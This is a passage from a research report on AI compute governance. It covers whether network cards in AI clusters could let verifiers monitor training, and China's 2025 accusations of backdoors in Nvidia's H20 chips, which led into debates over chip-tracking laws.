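| Oracle | Unclear for GPU traffic | Unclear | 72 in a Vera Rubin rack |
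| xAI, Colossus in 2024 | BlueField-3 SuperNIC | Yes, but its cores may be off | 8 |
| Google | None inside a TPU pod | No, inside a pod; unclear for GPU machines | Over 9,000 in an Ironwood pod |
| ByteDance, recommendation systems | RDMA card | Unclear | Unclear |

### From "widespread" to "covered"

The share of accelerators that a verifier could monitor through these cards is the product of two numbers:

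coverage = (share of accelerators in clusters with a DPU or SmartNIC) × (share of those whose east-west links the cards control)

The first number can be high while the second is low. Suppose the world had 1 million AI accelerators, divided as follows. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates.

| Assumed type of cluster | Accelerators | Has a DPU or SmartNIC? | Does it control the east-west links? |
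|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's own card on every link | 200,000 | Yes | Yes |
| DPU at the front end, plain cards between GPUs | 500,000 | Yes | No |
| BlueField-3 SuperNICs with their cores off | 100,000 | Yes | No |
| No DPU or SmartNIC | 200,000 | No | No |

Here 80% of accelerators are in clusters with a DPU or SmartNIC, but the cards control the east-west links of only a quarter of those accelerators, or 20% of the total. Using the 80% figure as the share of training traffic covered would overstate coverage by a factor of four.

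If the owners of the SuperNICs turned on the cores, coverage would rise to 30%. But the cloud company in the first row makes its own cards. If it uses half of its 200,000 accelerators to train its own models, a verifier checking that company couldn't rely on the cards in front of those 100,000 accelerators. Coverage by cards that are at least partly independent of the company being inspected would then fall from 20% to 10%.

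To calculate the real number, a verifier would need an inventory of each large cluster, with the number of accelerators, the card on each link, the mode it runs in and who can change that mode. Operators have little reason to publish this. Kennedy had to blur parts of the Colossus tour and describe others vaguely. Shipment figures can't replace this inventory, because they don't show which cards are still in use or which servers are training models, and they usually combine cards for AI clusters with cards for ordinary cloud servers.

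### Training inside one scale-up domain

Covering every network card would still miss a model trained entirely inside one scale-up domain. The size of that gap depends on how much computation a domain can do. The table shows how long one domain would need to match two earlier training runs, assuming that each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, about twice the average in Meta's Llama run.

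| Accelerators in the domain | Covenant-72B (about 5 × 10²³ operations) | Llama 3.1 405B (about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 years | 150 years |
| 72 | 80 days | 17 years |
| 144 | 40 days | 8 years |
| 384 | 15 days | 3 years |
| 9,000 | 15 hours | 7 weeks |

On these assumptions, a developer with one 72-GPU rack could train a model like Covenant-72B in under three months without sending any gradients through a network card. A run the size of Llama's would have to spread over many racks, and the cards could meter the traffic between them. A 9,000-chip TPU pod could finish Llama's run in seven weeks and reach 10²⁶ operations, the old US reporting threshold, in a little over four months.

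A card at the pod's front end could still count the training data coming in and the saved copies of the model going out. Regular saves of Llama's 6.5-terabyte training state would stand out on a quiet network, but would be harder to recognise if the operator also made large backups.

Larger domains also reduce the traffic that passes through the cards in jobs that span several domains. Suppose 72 GPUs each hold a full copy of a model with a 10-gigabyte gradient and are part of a very large all-reduce ring. If the GPUs are in nine servers of eight, each server sends about 20 gigabytes to the next one per training step, for a total of about 180 gigabytes. If they are in one 72-GPU rack, only the last GPU sends data outside the rack, so the total falls to about 20 gigabytes. A verifier who compared byte counts from the two clusters could wrongly conclude that the second was doing a ninth as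 much training.

### Replacing a plain card with a DPU

An owner can replace a plain network card with a DPU if the server has a suitable slot and enough power and cooling. This is harder where the manufacturer has built the network chips into the server's boards. Replacing a ConnectX-8 with a BlueField-3, which handles 400 gigabits per second, would halve the speed of an 800-gigabit link.

Replacing every card in the 8,000-card cluster from the membership example with a BlueField-3 would cost about $32 million at CITIC's price of $4,000 each, which is up from between $2,000 and $3,000 because memory has become more expensive. Colossus 1 cost about $46,500 per GPU, so one card per GPU would add about 9%. In Cankaya's tap study, the target for the cost of network taps is less than 5%, and ideally less than 1%. Replacing every card would miss both targets, although the owner could recover some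 of the money by selling the old ones.

There is little public data on the extra power. Introl's *DPUs and SmartNICs*, a vendor's blog post, gives ratings of 75 and 150 watts for two versions of Intel's E2100. At those ratings, 8,000 cards would use 0.6 to 1.2 megawatts, or 6% to 12% of the 10 megawatts assumed for the cluster. The real increase would be smaller because the plain cards they replace also use power.

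The cost of downtime depends on whether the training job can continue while technicians work. Suppose each of the 1,000 servers takes an hour and ten teams work at once, so the installation takes 100 hours. If the owner takes only ten servers offline at a time and the others keep running, the idle GPUs cost about $24,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. If all 8,000 GPUs sit idle for the full 100 hours, the cost is $2.4 million. Colossus's servers slide out on trays without leaving the rack, which should make the work quicker, though Kennedy couldn't open one during his visit because all of them were being used for training.

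### What changes as Vera Rubin spreads

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks could cover more links without a DPU on each one, because Astra lets one DPU control several SuperNICs. CITIC assumes one full DPU for every four accelerators in rack-scale systems, which would mean 18 DPUs in a 72-GPU rack instead of one per GPU.

In March 2026, Dell'Oro Group expected the largest cloud companies to begin moving to Vera Rubin later that year (*AI Infrastructure Expansion Drives Data Center IT Component Market Growth*, 2026). In the imaginary world of 1 million accelerators, replacing half of the 500,000 behind front-end DPUs with Vera Rubin systems would raise coverage from 20% to 45%, if the owners turned on Astra. This would take two and a half years if owners replaced a fifth of the 500,000 each year.

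Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Launches BlueField-4 DPU* (2025) lists xAI, Oracle and CoreWeave among the companies adopting DOCA, Nvidia's software for the cards. Such announcements don't show whether a company will stop configuring its SuperNICs from the host, because it can use DOCA just for storage or front-end security.

Some of the largest operators may also move away from Nvidia's cards. In July, Dell'Oro forecast that cloud companies would use more network chips of their own design, and CITIC says that Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu are already developing DPUs. These companies could put a programmable card on every gradient link, as Amazon has done, but a verifier would face the same drawback as with Nitro.

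## China's backdoor accusations and buyers' distrust of remotely governable hardware

Chinese companies that develop their own DPUs have a political reason to do so as well as a commercial one. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that someone abroad could track its H20 GPUs or turn them off. The regulator published no evidence that the H20 has such a feature. But a DPU that blocked a cluster's traffic on an outsider's orders would openly give that outsider much of the same power.

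### From a US bill to a Chinese summons

The dispute grew out of chip smuggling. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers import them legally into countries such as Malaysia and re-export them to China. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, members of both parties in Congress responded in May 2025 by introducing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have some way of verifying their location.

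One popular method of checking a chip's location uses a "landmark" server at a known location. The server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply that proves its identity, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres from a server in Kuala Lumpur, can't reply in less than 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can't shorten that minimum delay, only add to it. The method doesn't require the ability to turn the chip off.

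Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. That month, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location checks for advanced chips. The same month, China's Ministry of State Security warned the public about *backdoors* (hidden ways around a device's normal security controls) in foreign hardware.

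The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July and told it to explain the H20's security risks and submit supporting documents. In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC cited the US lawmakers' call for tracking and said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

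A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine at 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the more serious threat. The US memory-chip maker Micron failed a seven-week review in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products from their supply chains.

### A denial and a theory, but no test results

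*Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the CAC didn't name the experts. Even if Nvidia had mature shutdown technology, that wouldn't show that the H20 contained it.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day and published a longer reply in August, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which argues that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to decrypt messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. Nvidia accepts monitoring software as long as the user knows about it and consents. The post states Nvidia's policy clearly, but it can't do much to reassure a buyer who doesn't trust the company.

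Yuyuantiantan's *Yuyuan Tan* (2025), an article from an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, explains how a backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip might work. A circuit in the power management could shut off the chip after, say, 500 hours of use. The startup firmware could be set not to run if the chip was in the wrong place. An update to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, could carry the command to activate a backdoor. A Chinese security expert told Yuyuantiantan that a hardware shutdown would be fairly easy to add during production, though expensive.

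All of this is technically plausible. To show that the H20 has a backdoor, someone would have to find the circuit, extract the code from the firmware or trigger a shutdown on a real chip, and the article reports none of these. Proving that there is no backdoor is even harder. For example, an inspector could run a chip for three weeks without trouble and miss a timer set to go off after four. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, nonetheless demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

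Yuyuantiantan's article also relies on a report by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, on using chips to enforce rules. American research on governing AI hardware had thus become part of China's case against buying it. According to the article, the report found that many AI chips already have most of the necessary functions, though some are inactive. The article lists restricting chips in large clusters, a form of gating, among the possible uses.

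Western researchers have raised related concerns. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) warns that hardware monitoring meant for the largest AI developers could also be used to spy on legitimate users of the same hardware. O'Gara and colleagues want limits on who can see the information collected and how it can be used.

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips. Schneider and Zhang, in *H20 Hate From Official China*, take this as a sign that China's security agencies had some basis for their suspicions. The report supports the fear of tracking, but devices that officials add to shipments aren't evidence that Nvidia designed a backdoor into a chip or that anyone can turn an H20 off.

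### China's companies and regulators respond

The distrust came mainly from the state. Chinese companies had been eager to buy Nvidia's H20 chips, and DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 of them from its manufacturer because of strong Chinese demand.

In August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government or national security work. In September, the CAC went further, telling companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing a different Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times initially reported that the order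 covered all of Nvidia's AI chips, then withdrew the word "all".

Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had told data centres receiving state money to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign ones. That report concerned AI chips, so the rule may not cover network cards.

By August 2026, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, presumably mostly for uses outside data centres. Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it had licences to ship to China. It is unclear how much of this decline was China's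 choice, because US licensing rules also limited what Nvidia could sell.

### Tracking becomes a condition of supply

The Chip Security Act made slow progress until late 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, its main provisions are location checks, a duty on manufacturers to report suspected diversion, and a study of further safeguards. Remote shutdown is not among them, but a Chinese buyer might reasonably wonder whether the study will recommend it.

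Pressure on Congress increased in November, after media reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a suspected Chinese spy. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports that the attached bill would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring.

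Nvidia has built its own tracker, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers. It uses the GPUs' own readings and network delays to estimate their location. It also monitors the GPUs' health and checks their integrity, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Using the software was voluntary at first. Nvidia then reportedly required it of cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

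On 30 November 2026, Nvidia extended the requirement to non-US "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence will verify the chips' identities and locations for US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections.

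This doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial, because software that a customer knowingly installs isn't a hidden backdoor. But consent means less when a company could lose its supply of GPUs by refusing. Sixteen months after China complained about tracking, Nvidia was openly requiring it, mostly of buyers outside China.

Fleet Intelligence also runs on a server the customer controls, so a smuggler could remove it or perhaps feed it false readings. A tracker on a DPU would be harder to tamper with, which makes the card more useful to inspectors but also gives buyers more reason for alarm.

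Congress has another option that doesn't require changing the hardware. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers they report.

### From the GPU to the network card

The fear of remote shutdown also applies to network cards. Yuyuantiantan's shutdown scenario for the H20 required a hypothetical extra circuit, but a DPU already has a remote-management connection and can drop packets, which could stall a whole training run. On today's cards, the owner's administrators control these functions. A Chinese owner would have to worry that firmware signed by Nvidia might also let someone else control them.

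Data theft is a greater worry with a network card than with a GPU, because the card can read GPU memory and is already connected to a network, while a GPU needs other equipment to send data out of the building. But the buyer has a better chance of detecting theft by a card than a shutdown timer inside a GPU, since the timer sends no traffic and a switch from another manufacturer would record the card's packets going to an unexpected address.

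Network cards are also easier to refuse than GPUs, so a buyer who reluctantly accepts a suspect GPU may still reject a suspect card. Chinese developers rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, and Schneider and Zhang cite a Financial Times report that DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. RDMA over Ethernet, however, works with cards from several manufacturers, so a buyer could keep its Nvidia GPUs and replace the cards that connect them, at least in servers where the cards are separate parts.

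### Mellanox, Huawei and Chinese DPUs

China's antitrust case against Nvidia is directly about network hardware. China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. China's market regulator opened an investigation in late 2024. In September 2025, days before the RTX Pro 6000D order, it made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law (Gordon, 2025, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*).

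The case is about competition and supply, not backdoors, but it shows that buyers of foreign cards might also fear that the supplier will stop selling them. US export controls add to this fear because they can stop Nvidia from supplying products that China expects it to sell.

Alibaba introduced its own cloud processor, similar to a DPU, in 2022, and smaller Chinese companies such as Yusur make DPUs for other buyers. With a Chinese card, a Chinese owner would worry less that the US government could order the manufacturer to interfere with it, but a US verifier would probably distrust the card about as much as the US government distrusts Huawei.

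Western governments restricted Huawei over concerns much like China's about Nvidia. US officials pointed to Chinese laws that could compel the company to help intelligence agencies, and in 2022 the United States stopped authorising new Huawei telecoms equipment for sale. The United States has also tampered with network equipment itself. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 describe National Security Agency staff intercepting shipments of network devices, adding surveillance implants and sending the devices on to the buyers.

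### Three motives for one purchasing decision

Schneider and Zhang argue that several parts of the Chinese government had their own reasons to criticise the H20. Those reasons all lead to the same advice, not to buy the chip, but different things would change each agency's position.

| Motive | Evidence in the H20 case | What might change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Security fear | The notices were strongest for government and national security work | Tests that China controls |
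| Bargaining | The summons came during trade talks, about two weeks after the US lifted its block | A better offer on tariffs or export controls |
| Industrial policy | Yuyuantiantan also called the H20 slow and inefficient, while Huawei was preparing a new AI chip | Chinese chips that are too scarce or too slow |

Analysts disagreed about the balance of China's motives. Notebookcheck quotes one who thought China now saw Nvidia's hardware as a bargaining chip and another who expected mainly symbolic pressure. The motives can also reinforce one another. Schneider and Zhang suggest that China's security agencies wanted to push Nvidia into fighting the US bills, and Nvidia did argue publicly against mandatory kill switches in its blog post.

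Security fears alone don't explain very well why China ordered companies to cancel commercial purchases of foreign chips. If backdoors were the only concern, China could have kept the chips out of sensitive systems and let ByteDance use them to recommend videos. Industrial policy explains the order better, although a security agency might also fear a shutdown that hit many large companies at once.

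### What could reassure a buyer

Open designs, such as the security processor that Petrie and colleagues propose, ease buyers' fear that the vendor designed in a hidden function. Buyers would still have to trust that the factory built the published design, and an open processor on an otherwise closed card would leave most of the card unexamined.

**Inspection by the buyer** goes further, but Britain's experience with Huawei was discouraging. From 2010, Huawei paid for a centre where cleared British staff examined its equipment and source code. The centre's oversight board warned in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because inspectors couldn't confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The board attributed the defects it found to poor engineering, not to the Chinese state. Despite years of inspection, Britain ordered Huawei's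 equipment removed from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. It gave the order in 2020, after new US sanctions disrupted the company's chip supply.

Leaving out remote shut-off answers the fear that another government could stop a training run, but not the fear of surveillance. A card that only counts traffic is much easier for buyers to accept than one that can block it, though the verifier can then no longer block traffic. The vendor could still add a shut-off in a later update, so the buyer would also need control over when updates are installed.

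Threshold signing could give several parties joint control of updates, so that Washington couldn't simply order Nvidia to send a malicious one. A suspicious buyer such as China would probably want a veto, which would also let it block urgent security patches. Joint control also can't reveal a backdoor circuit already in the chip.

Taps the buyer can watch best address the fear of spying through the verifier's equipment, because the buyer can check everything sent to the verifier. If the taps also copy incoming traffic, they might record a shutdown command, though probably too late to prevent the shutdown, and they can't reveal a shutdown timer that needs no command.

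These remedies don't give an industrial ministry a reason to buy fewer Huawei chips, but better access to American chips might. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable monitoring could reduce the need for export controls and give chip companies more customers, though they caution that governments might need extremely high confidence before lifting any controls. Congress is moving towards tighter controls. According to Eastland, another measure in the defence bill would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
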